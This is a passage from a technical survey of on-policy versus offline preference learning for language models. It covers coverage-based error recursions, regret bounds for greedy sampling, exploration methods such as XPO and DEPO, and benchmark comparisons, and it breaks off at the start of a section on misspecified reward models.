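Feeding each round's error into the next gives a recursion that starts at u₀ = R. As an illustration, suppose coverage grows as C(u) = eᵘ, with R = 10, β = 0.1, and 88,000 comparisons per round. Suppose also that A = 1/β² = 100, with every other constant dropped.

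| Round | Scaled error before | Coverage C(u) | Scaled error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22,026 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 148 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 1.04 | 0.034 |

The first batch only halves the error, but that cuts the coverage number from 22,026 to 148, so a second batch of the same size is far more effective. By the fourth round, coverage is nearly perfect and the error is down to about √(A/n), which more rounds of this size won't lower.

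The theorem shows that, in general, if the first batch is large enough to halve the error, every later batch of that size at least halves it too, until the error approaches the floor. Larger batches reduce the error by a larger factor each round. The proof needs √C(u) to be a convex function of u. A convex curve that lies below a straight line at two points lies below it everywhere in between, so if halving is guaranteed at u = R and near the floor, it is guaranteed for every error in between. The convexity condition is mild, because the proof also works with any convex upper bound on √C(u), such as exp(u), though the first batch must then be larger.

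After K rounds, the scaled error is at most the larger of R/2ᴷ and a constant multiple of √(A/n). The initial coverage C(R) is not in this bound and affects only how large the batches must be for the process to start. Kim and colleagues also show that KL(π‖π*) is at most u², so the lost value per response is at most βu². After the fourth round in the table, this bound is about 0.0001.

### The gap between on-policy and offline learning

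Poor coverage continues to increase an offline learner's error. Kim and colleagues prove this using a prompt with d possible responses, all nearly equally likely under the target policy. The reference policy produces one of them with probability of only about exp(−√2·R), and its reward can be learned only from pairs that contain it. They then choose several candidate values for this reward, so close together that n reference-policy pairs aren't enough to distinguish them reliably. Any estimator will pick the wrong candidate at least half the time, and the resulting error is at least of order √(dC(R)/n).

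This lower bound applies to every way of analysing the data, including pessimism. However, it describes the worst case and assumes that the data come from the reference policy. If the comparisons came from another model, that model's coverage would replace C, so the bound may be much smaller for a developer with a good archive of varied responses.

To reach a scaled error of ε, offline learning therefore needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C·ln(R/ε). These formulas omit constants and some logarithms, treat d as at most polynomial in R, and set β to about 1/R, which keeps the true rewards bounded as R grows. With R = 10 and C = 22,026 as before, they give:

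| Target scaled error ε | Lost value, at most | Offline comparisons | On-policy comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 22,000 | 51,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 2.2 million | 101,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 220 million | 1 million |

For a rough estimate, repeated rounds have no advantage here. They reduce the feedback needed by a factor of 22 at ε = 0.1 and 220 at ε = 0.01. The saving then stops growing, because both amounts are now proportional to 1/ε² and their ratio is C/R². Kim and colleagues call the separation exponential, since the offline learner multiplies C by 1/ε² and the on-policy learner multiplies it only by a logarithm. That description is fair, but the savings are largest when the policy has almost nothing left to gain.

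The omitted constants are enormous. With ten features, the best-conditioned covariance possible and 95% confidence, the explicit formula for A requires a first batch of more than 800 billion comparisons before the theorem applies to this example. The theorem is therefore unsuitable for planning how many comparisons to collect, but it establishes the rate and shows that poor initial coverage stops mattering after the early rounds.

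The factor exp(4βR) depends on the problem. It is about 55 when θ* has length at most 1, and about 3,000 when θ* may have length 2. Reducing β does not help, because R = ‖θ*‖/β then increases, and C can grow exponentially with R. Kim and colleagues note that standard implementations set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

### When the first batch is too small

Both learners need roughly C comparisons before they can start. Repeating rounds doesn't remove this requirement, and with fewer comparisons the loop can make the estimate worse.

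Suppose that in the 1% example, with β = 0.25, the first round has only 50 pairs, and the developer limits the estimated reward advantage to between −1 and 1. There is a 37% chance that no pair contains both responses, in which case the labels provide no information about the reward advantage. There is another 11% chance that at least one pair contains both, but the good response loses every time. The maximum likelihood estimate is then −1, and the next policy gives the good response about 0.02% of the time. Only about one pair in 2,700 now contains both responses, so the data are about 50 times less informative than in the first round. If the estimate stayed at −1, the developer would wait 54 rounds on average for the next useful comparison.

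The claim that coverage improves therefore applies only after a decent start. A reference policy that produces the best responses 1% of the time can provide that start with a reasonable amount of feedback. If the chance is one in a billion, reaching the threshold this way would take far too much feedback, which is the main argument for choosing comparisons deliberately.

Kim and colleagues use the same analysis to recommend dividing a labelling budget into large batches early and late, with smaller ones in between. The batch needed to halve an error of u is proportional to C(u)/u², which is large at the start, when coverage is bad, and again at the end, when the developer wants precision. In the illustration above, the required batch is 88,000 comparisons at u = 10, 780 at u = 2.5, and 19,000 at u = 0.16. They prove that this approach works when C(u) grows faster than u² at large distances.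 Batches of 88,000, 2,400, 780, 890, 1,900, 5,600 and 99,000 reach the same error of 0.034 as the four equal rounds, with about 200,000 comparisons instead of 352,000.

### Greedy sampling and logarithmic regret

Most developers pool their old and new comparisons. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop that does this and bounds its regret. In each round the learner draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, obtains a label, refits the reward to all the data, and puts the estimate directly into the closed-form expression for the next policy. "Greedy" refers to using the estimate directly; the policy still samples at random rather than always picking the response with the highest score.

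Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the learner has a finite list of N candidate reward functions, one of which is correct. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(T) ≤ (4/β)·exp(2/β + 1)·D·log(NT/δ).

D is the eluder dimension, which measures how often a new pair can still surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. For a linear reward, it is roughly the number of features times a logarithm. Apart from D, the regret grows only with the logarithm of T. In ordinary bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with no KL penalty, the worst-case regret of even the best method grows like √T. A greedy learner can do much worse there, because it may settle on an inferior option and never try the better one again.

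The KL penalty changes the result in two ways. It makes small mistakes cheap. Wu and colleagues use the inequality

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β)·E[(error in estimated reward)²],

where the expectation is over a policy between π̂ and π*. J is smooth and π* is at its peak, so a small departure costs only a second-order amount. If the squared error after t rounds is about 1/t, the losses over 10,000 rounds add up to about 10. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its weight on one response, and the loss can be proportional to the error itself. Losses of 1/√t would add up to about 198.

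The penalty also keeps the data relevant by guaranteeing a minimum probability for every response that has positive probability under the reference policy. A response that the current estimate wrongly rates as poor therefore keeps appearing, and its comparisons eventually correct the estimate. With estimated rewards between 0 and 1, the minimum is exp(−1/β) times the reference probability. This guarantee requires β and π_ref to stay fixed, since refreshing the reference policy each round could multiply the minimum by another factor of exp(−1/β) each time, shrinking it toward zero.

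This minimum shrinks so fast as β falls that the bound becomes weak. Its leading constant, (4/β)·exp(2/β + 1), is about 80 at β = 1 and 53 billion at β = 0.1. Total regret can't exceed 2T in this setting, so at β = 0.1 the theorem doesn't improve on that limit until T reaches tens of billions of rounds. Methods based on optimism avoid the exponential factor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the difference and leave open whether the regret of greedy sampling really includes this factor or the proof is just loose.

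Their simulations don't settle whether on-policy rounds improve the estimate unaided. They used six possible responses with randomly generated rewards and averaged five runs. At β = 1, greedy sampling performed almost as well as optimism, with slightly higher cumulative regret as the rounds went on. They also ran greedy sampling alone at β = 1/2 and 1/3, and it still converged. None of these values is near the range that language-model developers use, and with only six responses, greedy sampling has few it could miss.

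Wu and colleagues also prove an offline result. If a fixed dataset covers the pairs that the reference policy would produce, a greedy policy fitted to it once needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/v to bring the lost value down to v. This matches the rate in Kim and colleagues' offline result, which requires C/ε² comparisons for a parameter error of ε. Lost value grows with the square of the parameter error, so C/ε² comparisons correspond to something of order C/v for a lost value of v. The case for on-policy learning therefore rests on the multiplying factor, which falls from C to about R² once coverage has improved.

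The regret bound therefore gives only limited support for repetition. Wu and colleagues obtain the same 1/v rate, with an exponential factor in front, both online and offline, so their theorems give no reason to prefer many rounds to one large batch. The theorems do show that a developer who repeats the loop greedily will not get permanently stuck if the model is correct and the penalty stays fixed. The main theorem extends this result to preferences that no reward function can describe, but with a larger exponential constant.

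### Learning only which response is best

Regret in this sense counts every wrong probability in the policy, including those of responses nobody would choose. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) argues that many applications need only the top of the ranking, such as a system that generates several drafts and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. Kang's "temperature-zero regret" is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response that the estimate ranks first. The loop still collects comparisons with the randomized policy, but now draws both responses from it.

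By this measure the expected total regret stays below a constant however long the loop runs. It is at most

Δ·(1 + ⌈log(2N)/c⌉ + 1/(eᶜ − 1)),

where Δ is the largest loss a wrong choice can cause and N is now the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class to a certain accuracy. The constant c is the rate at which each further comparison reduces the chance of a harmful mistake. For offline data from the reference policy, the expected loss after n comparisons is at most 2Δ·N₀·exp(−c₀n), with similar constants N₀ and c₀. Getting it below ε takes only about log(1/ε) comparisons.

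The key assumption is a margin by which the best response to every prompt beats all the others, with the same minimum size under every reward function the learner might fit. A harmful mistake then requires an estimate that is wrong by at least a fixed amount, and such an estimate predicts the labels measurably worse than the true reward function does. Because the KL penalty ensures that every supported pair of responses can still be sampled, each round adds evidence against that estimate. The probability that it still fits best therefore falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

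The floor on pair probabilities also affects c. If rewards are at most B in size, the online c contains a factor of exp(−8B/β), which makes the bound on total regret correspondingly larger. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound grows by a factor of e⁸⁰. The offline rate has no such factor because the data come from the reference policy. By this measure, a single batch has a stronger guarantee than repeated rounds.

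If the class of reward functions is connected, as a ball of parameter vectors is, the margin requires all its members to have the same best response before any data arrive. This is because gradually changing a reward function that ranks response A first into one that ranks response B first would at some point produce a tie for first place, which the margin rules out. The theorem is therefore nontrivial only when the class consists of separate pieces, such as a finite list of candidates. Kang defends the margin as a requirement that people can notice the difference between the best response and the others, but with language models the others include close paraphrases of the best response.

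Kang's simulation shows that the behaviour can occur without the full assumption. It reuses the six-response design of Wu and colleagues, with the problem selected so that the best response always leads by at least 0.27. The fitted class includes a reward function that rates all six responses equally, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Across 50 runs at each of β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the greedy loop's loss per round still fell almost to zero well before round 100. The offline version, which never updates its policy, also learned the winner quickly. It improved rapidly over its first 1,000 comparisons, and an exponential curve described the decline in its loss better than one proportional to 1/n.

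### Tests on language models

Kim and colleagues ran two experiments comparing on-policy DPO with its offline version. In both, the labels came from a trained reward model rather than from people.

In the first experiment, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters learned to summarize posts from the TL;DR dataset. A Pythia reward model with 6.9 billion parameters scored two summaries of each post. The on-policy version generated new summaries in each of five rounds, while the offline version made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Both used β = 0.1, and the results are averages over five runs. On-policy training improved both the reward score and the win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-5 mini. Offline training levelled off early and even got worse after its first pass.

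The second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, with prompts from the UltraFeedback collection, labels from the reward model ArmoRM and β = 0.05. AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, gave these win rates:

| Training | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0% | 31.4% |
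| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% | 43.5% |

The on-policy model starts behind the offline one, roughly catches up in the second round and finishes 4.2 points ahead after adjustment for length, or 2.4 points ahead without it. Each round helps, but by less than the last. This fits the theory, though three rounds are too few to test for geometric convergence. The two models are close on other abilities. The offline model does better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions (57.2 against 55.5), and on the ARC science questions (65.6 against 64.5). The on-policy model is slightly ahead in mathematics and commonsense reasoning.

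The summarization result has a serious weakness as evidence for coverage improvement. The on-policy version received new labels in all five rounds, while the offline version reused one round's labels five times, so some of the difference may reflect more data. The same may be true of the chat experiment. Neither experiment measured the error in a reward parameter or the coverage of the policies, so they test the theory's practical prediction but not its mechanism. Anthropic's 2022 experiment is better evidence that the source of the responses matters because it gave both sides the same amount of human data, although the dataset that performed better was also more varied.

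Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, offer a different explanation for the success of repeated rounds. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data, and treated a scorer built on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral as the true reward. Their repeated version of DPO fitted a separate reward model to the original labels, then used it to label new responses in each of three rounds. Because the true scorer provided no further labels, the later rounds added no information about the true reward, yet the repeated version beat offline DPO at both model sizes.

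Coverage improvement can't explain that result, because it works by making new labels from the true source more informative. The researchers instead credit much of the gain to the separate reward model, which matched the true choice probabilities more closely than the DPO policy's implied reward did and judged newly generated responses more accurately. They then trained a policy on this reward model's probabilities without generating any new responses. That policy performed about as well as the repeated version and took about 42% less time to train. They still think learning from the model's own responses probably explains part of the gain.

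Their account weakens the broader argument that repeated DPO usually beats offline DPO, so coverage must be improving. It doesn't transfer directly to the experiments by Kim and colleagues, where a separate reward model labelled the summarization pairs for both versions of DPO. A cleaner test would give both versions the same number of fresh labels from the same scorer and vary only which policy writes the responses.

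## The view that comparisons must be chosen deliberately

On-policy learning speeds up only after the developer has collected some useful comparisons. If the base policy almost never writes the best response, annotators almost never see it, and refitting the reward to the comparisons they did make won't help. Researchers who take this view call sampling from the current policy "passive exploration" and want the developer to choose pairs for the information their labels would provide.

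### Waiting for a rare response

Suppose again that a prompt has a good response and an ordinary one, but the reference policy now gives the good one much more rarely, with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about once in 22,000 responses. The good response's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.05. The target policy still gives the good response 99.995% of the time, because the factor exp(1/β) = e²⁰ outweighs its low starting probability. J is about 0.5 lower for the reference policy than for the target policy.

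If both responses are sampled from the reference policy, only one comparison in 11,000 contains both options, and the rest compare a response with itself. A first batch of 10,000 comparisons has a 40% chance of containing no useful pair. In that case neither the estimate nor the policy changes, so the second batch is no more likely to contain a useful pair than the first.

As with the batch of 50 pairs, an unlucky start makes the wait longer. A developer who refits after every label and keeps the estimated advantage between −1 and 1 waits an average of about five trillion comparisons for the next useful pair if the good response loses its first comparison.

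Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove a general result of this kind. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy over two responses for which, with at least a constant probability, every policy online DPO produces during the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) comparisons falls short of the optimum by 1/8 or more. The formula gives 6 comparisons at β = 0.05, 259 at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The guaranteed delay is therefore trivial in the upper part of the range developers use and serious at the bottom. Actual delays can be much longer, as the example shows.

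### Optimism with two policies

A standard remedy is optimism, which means treating uncertain rewards as if they were the highest values the data allow. In the example, before any labels arrive, the advantage of the good response could be as high as 1. The policy for that value gives the good response almost every time. Pairing that policy's output with a response from the reference policy produces a useful comparison immediately, and a few dozen labels are enough to check whether the guess of 1 was right.

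With thousands of features, the developer needs a systematic way to find what is still uncertain. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, use two policies with different jobs. The main policy tries to be good, and the "enhancer" tries to be informative. For two policies π and π′, let v be the difference between their average features on a prompt, and let U(π, π′) = √(vᵀV⁻¹v), where V is the matrix of past feature differences that defines the confidence ellipsoid. U is large when annotators have seldom compared responses that differ in the way these two policies do. Each round has four steps:

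1. Fit θ̂ to all the comparisons so far and put it into the closed form. This gives the main policy π₁.
2. Find every policy π that could still be the best one, meaning that ρ·U(π, π₁) is at least β·KL(π‖π₁) when both are added up over the round's prompts. Here ρ is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid.
3. From this set, pick the policy with the largest total U(π, π₁). This is the enhancer π₂.
4. For each prompt, draw one response from π₁ and one from π₂, and have an annotator compare them.

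The test in the second step comes from a short calculation. The main policy π₁ is optimal under the estimated reward, and π* is worse under that reward by exactly β·KL(π*‖π₁). Under the true reward, π* is at least as good as π₁. The estimate is therefore wrong about the difference between the two policies by at least β·KL(π*‖π₁), and the ellipsoid limits this error to ρ·U(π*, π₁). So π* passes the test in every round with high probability.

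The same calculation bounds the loss of the main policy:

J(π*) − J(π₁) ≤ ρ·U(π*, π₁) ≤ ρ·U(π₂, π₁)

The last step holds because π* was one of the candidates and the enhancer has the largest U among them. If the main policy is poor, the next pair that annotators compare must be uncertain, so the labels will be informative. This can happen only a limited number of times, because every such label enlarges V in the uncertain direction. With 1,000 features and λ = 1, the uncertainty of a single compared pair can exceed 0.5 at most about 23,000 times, however long the loop runs.

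In the wine-stain example after the aggressive update, a comparison that includes the hot-water answer C is about 2.3 times as uncertain as one between A and B. The enhancer would therefore favour C at first. Once enough labels showed that C was bad, policies that favour C would fail the test and annotators would stop seeing it. A method that only maximized information would keep showing them C.

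Xiong and colleagues prove that the main policy comes within ε of the optimum in at least one round after about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. This number does not depend on the reference policy's coverage. However, the theorem requires the number of rounds T to satisfy T ≥ d·log T, which means about 9,100 rounds for 1,000 features, while the Llama 3 developers ran six. Kim and colleagues also object to the number of rounds, and add that the developer must compute a new exploration policy for each round.

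Neural networks also have no closed formula for U. Xiong and colleagues regard some existing practices as rough substitutes, such as sampling the two responses from different model versions or at different temperatures, or comparing the best of four drafts with the worst. They did not test the enhancer on a language model; in their experiment, the second response always came from a fixed reference policy. With the same 77,000 labels from a 13-billion-parameter reward model, this loop reached an average reward of 2.67, against 2.15 for offline DPO. But a method that generated new responses and scored them with a reward model fitted to the original labels reached 2.59. Most of the gain over offline DPO therefore required neither fresh labels nor optimistically chosen comparisons.

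### Exploration bonuses

Xie and colleagues get optimism from a single policy. Their algorithm, XPO, keeps the DPO objective and adds one term to the loss:

loss(π) = −ℓ(π) + α·Σᵢ log π(ãᵢ|xᵢ)

Here ℓ(π) is the log-likelihood of all the choices so far, ãᵢ is a response from the reference policy, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Each comparison pairs ãᵢ with a response from the current policy. Minimizing the loss lowers the probability of responses the reference policy usually produces and leaves more for others, to the extent that this is consistent with the labels.

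This counts as optimism because, for given rewards of the reference responses, lowering log π(ã|x) raises the highest value of J that any policy could achieve on the prompt if r were the true reward. This follows from the logarithm of the closed form, log π(ã|x) = log π_ref(ã|x) + r(x,ã)/β − log Z(x), where β·log Z(x) is that highest value.

In the rare-response example, an estimated advantage of 1 makes the average of log π(ã|x) about −10, while an advantage of 0 or −1 leaves it within 0.002 of zero. Without informative labels, the bonus therefore selects the optimistic estimate by a wide margin. Drawing the second response from the reference policy also matters, because two draws from the optimistic policy would both be the good response and the label would provide no information. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both from the current policy can stop exploration at small β even if the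 reference policy has good coverage.

The guarantee replaces the reference policy's coverage with "coverability", which measures how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover every policy in the class. With two responses, coverability is at most 2, because a sampler could show each response half the time. The number of comparisons needed for a loss of ε is proportional to coverability divided by ε², with no factor of exp(1/β).

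The theorem assumes that training finds the minimum of this loss, which may be hard because the bonus makes the problem non-convex even for linear rewards. In the example, its average slope is exactly zero at the reference policy, where training starts, so gradient descent begins on a plateau far from the good solution.

Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) implements the same idea through the reward. It fits a reward function to the comparisons, with a bonus for reward functions whose best achievable J is high. Li and colleagues argue that bonuses of this form fail, and prove that under the usual KL penalty, adding such a bonus to the reward fit leaves the resulting policies unchanged.

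The cause is the constant c(x) that comparisons can't identify. Raising this constant increases the bonus without encouraging any new response. The objection is weaker once the constant is fixed, which VPO does by requiring the average reward under a chosen calibration policy to be zero. Substituting that condition into the closed form turns the bonus into −β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over the calibration policy's responses. If the calibration policy is π_ref, this is XPO's bonus again, and it does change the policy.

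Li and colleagues find a worse problem with other penalties. If the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), replaces the usual penalty, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) over reference responses. That average is highest when π equals π_ref, so the bonus pulls the policy back toward the reference policy. This bonus is XPO's term with the sign reversed. Their General Exploratory Bonus corrects the reward with a term that depends on the reference policy, so that it encourages rarely sampled responses more strongly. They report that it generally beats the passive version of the loop under several penalties.

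In practice, however, they treat responses that are rare under π_ref as rare in the data. A response that was rare at the start can have thousands of labels by the fifth round and still count as unexplored. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by tracking the comparisons themselves. They object that earlier bonuses are averages over the policy's own responses, and that a limited record of past comparisons can't estimate these averages well. A few unlucky labels may then stop the policy from sampling a promising kind of response for many rounds.

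Their method, DEPO, turns each pair's margin of error, b, into a bonus. During training, it adds the sum of σ(β·log(π/π_ref) + b) over past responses to the objective. Since the slope of σ is steepest at zero, adding b strengthens the upward push only on responses whose β·log(π/π_ref) has fallen below −b/2. The bonus therefore mainly helps responses that the policy has already made less likely, which fits the stated worry. But the sum leaves out any response that no policy has produced. DEPO's regret theorem also assumes that every round adds some information in all directions, and under that assumption a greedy loop would not get stuck either.

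### Two comparisons with passive loops

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using a preference model in place of annotators. The passive baseline was the same three-round loop with α set to zero. They also evaluated a published model from the *RLHF Workflow* project. That project used the same starting model, prompts and preference model, but drew eight responses per prompt and trained on the best and the worst.

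| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Passive DPO, three rounds | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, three rounds | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| Best and worst of eight, three rounds | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO finishes 2.0 and 2.3 points ahead of the passive loop on the two chat benchmarks and 3.0 ahead in mathematics, after being slightly behind on all three after one round. The researchers caution that repeating a run with a different random seed can move the chat win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO's lead on either chat benchmark. Choosing the best and worst of eight responses also gives mixed results. It gains 4.4 points on AlpacaEval and 5.7 in mathematics but loses 1.8 on Arena-Hard, and it uses four times as many responses.

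Neither comparison shows that passive sampling missed anything. Exploration should clearly help when good responses are rare, but the published benchmarks don't control for how rare they are.

### Designing the comparisons in advance

Experimental design is an older approach that starts from the matrix of feature differences. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of this matrix, which shrinks the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest prediction variance over all the options. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that the two designs coincide and that, with d features, the smallest achievable maximum variance is d in standardized units.

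For the wine-stain prompt, the G-optimal design shows each of the three answers a third of the time. After 1,000 comparisons, the standard errors are 0.15 for correctness and 0.12 for detail, compared with 0.29 and 0.10 for pairs from the aggressively updated policy. If the developer also skips pairs of identical answers, which leaves the likelihood valid, the design's errors fall to 0.12 and 0.10.

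Kim and colleagues use this idea to finish in two rounds. For each prompt, they find the distribution over responses that minimizes the worst-case variance around its own average. They then solve a second G-optimal problem, over all prompts and responses together, to determine how often each prompt should appear. The developer can compute the resulting fixed sampler before any training.

In the first round, half the pairs come from this sampler and half from the reference policy. The developer then runs DPO and, in the second round, replaces the reference policy's half with pairs from the updated policy. The sampler's pairs make the first estimate accurate enough in every direction for the updated policy to cover the target policy. The updated policy's pairs then make the estimate precise for the responses that the target policy would produce.

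Each round needs on the order of d·R²/ε² comparisons, where R is again the largest ‖θ*‖/β and ε is now the error in reward differences under the target policy, in units of β. With d = 10, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. This number doesn't depend on coverage. If the reference policy had the worst coverage number the theory allows, e²⁰ or about 485 million, plain on-policy DPO would need more than two billion comparisons by the equivalent formula, although the error in that formula is in the parameter itself rather than in reward differences.

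The design is hard to compute because it requires a search over every possible response to every prompt, and a language model's possible responses include all texts up to some length. A developer can instead apply the same criterion to a pool of drafts sampled from some policy, but the comparisons can then include only responses in that pool.

Randomized exploration needs less computation. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour draw a reward parameter randomly around the estimate, with more spread in directions that annotators have seldom compared, and optimize the policy for that draw. In the rare-response example, a draw above 0.5 makes the good response the more likely one, which happens a quarter of the time if the draw is uniform between −1 and 1. A second version of their algorithm collects a batch of candidate pairs and uses optimal design to choose which to label.

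### Sampling to match the policy objective

A design that estimates every direction equally well uses labels on differences that hardly affect J. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) instead examines which pairs would make a step of reward fitting also improve the policy.

Let r̂ be the current estimate and π the policy it produces. The gradient of J with respect to θ is proportional to the average of (Δr* − Δr̂)·Δφ over pairs from π. The gradient of the expected log-likelihood is the average of (σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr̂))·Δφ over whatever pairs the annotators see. When the estimate is close, σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr̂) is about σ′(Δr̂)·(Δr* − Δr̂). Each pair's term in the likelihood gradient therefore has an extra factor of σ′(Δr̂), which gives little weight to pairs with a large estimated gap. Sampling each pair in proportion to 1/σ′(Δr̂) cancels this factor.

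Since 1/σ′(z) = 2 + eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ, this sampler is easy to build. It draws some pairs from π as usual. For the rest, it draws one response from a policy proportional to π·exp(r̂) and the other from a policy proportional to π·exp(−r̂). Relative to a pair with no estimated gap, a pair with an estimated gap of 2 appears 2.4 times as often as it would under π.

This runs against the usual advice from Fisher information, which favours nearly even pairs, because that advice aims for an accurate parameter rather than a quick improvement in J. PILAF also stays close to the current policy. At β = 0.1, π is proportional to π_ref·exp(10·r̂), and the two modified policies change the 10 to 11 and 9. A response that π never produces will rarely appear under either of them, so PILAF makes better use of a policy with decent coverage but does little to make rare responses appear sooner.

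### When rewards differ a lot

XPO's bound avoids exp(1/β), but it contains exp(2·r_max), where r_max is the range of the rewards. The number of comparisons grows with the square of this factor, exp(4·r_max), which is about 55 at r_max = 1 and 485 million at r_max = 5. Xie and colleagues called this an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model and noted that every earlier guarantee had it.

Lopsided comparisons carry almost no information. Suppose the best response has a reward of 10, the current policy's typical response has a reward of 9, and annotators always compare them against a poor response with a reward of 0. The best response wins 99.995% of the time and the typical one 99.988%, so telling them apart takes a huge number of labels. If the comparison response instead has a reward of 9, they win 73% and 50% of the time, and a few dozen labels are enough.

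The 2025 paper *Avoiding exp(Rmax) Scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* uses this to remove the exponential factor. It runs the loop in stages and replaces the opponent with the improved policy after each stage, so that important comparisons stay close. Within a stage, it bounds the shortfall in the probability of beating the opponent, which Zhang and colleagues call preference regret. The number of comparisons then grows polynomially with the reward range, so the exponential factor was a consequence of the choice of opponent. The factor still applies when estimating the size of a large gap, because learning whether a response's reward is 9 or 10 above the alternative's requires lopsided comparisons unless intermediate responses can link the two.

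DEPO also replaces its opponent at regular intervals, but the theoretical version of its margin b still grows exponentially with the permitted size of θ*.

### Fewer labels, but as many drafts

Choosing comparisons deliberately can reduce the number of labels needed without reducing the number of responses the model has to generate. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count labels and generated responses separately in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*. Let M be the largest value of π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x), which is about 22,000 in the rare-response example. They prove that any algorithm that learns from far fewer labels than there are possible responses must, in the worst case, generate at least on the order of min(M, exp(1/(2β))) responses. This holds for rewards with a range of 1 and at least 1/β³ features (8,000 features at β = 0.05).

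The bound applies even if the developer can sample from the policy for any θ, not just the current one. In the paper's construction, a single hidden response has a high reward, and a policy will produce it only if its θ points almost exactly in the right direction. The developer can just try a high value of θ when there is one feature, as in the example, but with thousands of features there are too many directions to try, and drawing about M responses from the base model takes less work.

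Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit. It draws many pairs from the reference policy but requests labels only when √(ΔφᵀV⁻¹Δφ) exceeds a threshold, so the number of labelled pairs stays bounded however many the model generates. In a second phase, it refits the reward and samples from a modified policy that ignores estimated reward differences where uncertainty is still high. This phase can be cautious rather than optimistic because the exploration was done in the first phase.

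In the rare-response example, the filter discards every pair of identical responses. The model still generates about 11,000 pairs before one is useful, but the annotator sees only that one. When labels come from people and drafts cost a fraction of a cent, the filter provides most of the benefit expected from optimism. Foster and colleagues also prove that methods like XPO, which explore only with policies of the closed form, can't be both label-efficient and fast to compute in the worst case. Their analysis assumes numerical rewards instead of comparisons, though they say the algorithm extends readily to comparisons.

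### What separates this view from greedy sampling

The two sides' theorems are compatible. Kim and colleagues accept that there is an initial wait, but object that the lower bounds do not describe how fast the error falls afterwards.

In the analysis of Wu and colleagues, exploration is unnecessary if the reward model is correct, the reference policy and β stay fixed, and the first batch is larger than the coverage threshold. When β is small and the threshold exceeds the labelling budget, their regret bound is too weak to give greedy sampling a useful guarantee. The disagreement is therefore about how often the threshold exceeds the budget with real models.

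Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which existing base models cover good responses well on tasks of interest. It also helps that prompts share features. If politeness is rare in answers to one prompt but common in answers to others, the linear model learns its weight from the others. Passive sampling fails only when some valuable feature is rare across all prompts. That seems unlikely for tone or clarity but more plausible for a new proof technique, which is the kind of case Xie and colleagues use to motivate exploration.

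An experiment could settle the matter by varying how rare a valuable feature is. The developer would train several base models to show the feature in one response out of 10, 1,000, 100,000 or 10 million, and would use a known scorer as the true reward. The developer would then run a greedy loop and an exploratory loop on each model, giving both loops equal numbers of labels and equal numbers of generated responses. A third loop would sample greedily but label only pairs whose features differ, because otherwise a gain from filtering pairs could be mistaken for a gain from optimism.

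With 10,000 comparisons in the first round, passive sampling should produce about 1,800 informative pairs at a frequency of 1 in 10, about 20 at 1 in 1,000, 0.2 at 1 in 100,000 and 0.002 at 1 in 10 million. If the greedy view is right about practice, the loops should perform alike at the first two frequencies, and a survey of real base models should find few valuable features rarer than 1 in 1,000. If the case for exploration is right, there should be a wide gap between the loops at 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 10 million, the result of Foster and colleagues implies that exploration also fails in the worst case, unless the developer also generates millions of drafts.

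## The view that the feedback loop corrupts the estimate

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that some value of θ reproduces the annotators' choice probabilities. If no value does, the reward model is misspecified, and the estimate converges to whichever θ best fits the pairs that annotators compared. More labels bring the estimate closer to the best fit for the current policy's pairs, but the next policy update produces different pairs and so changes the best fit.

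### Every policy has its own best fit

With unlimited comparisons from a policy π, maximum likelihood converges to the pseudo-true parameter

θ†(π) = argmin_θ E_π[KL(P(a preferred to a′) ‖ σ(θ·Δφ))],

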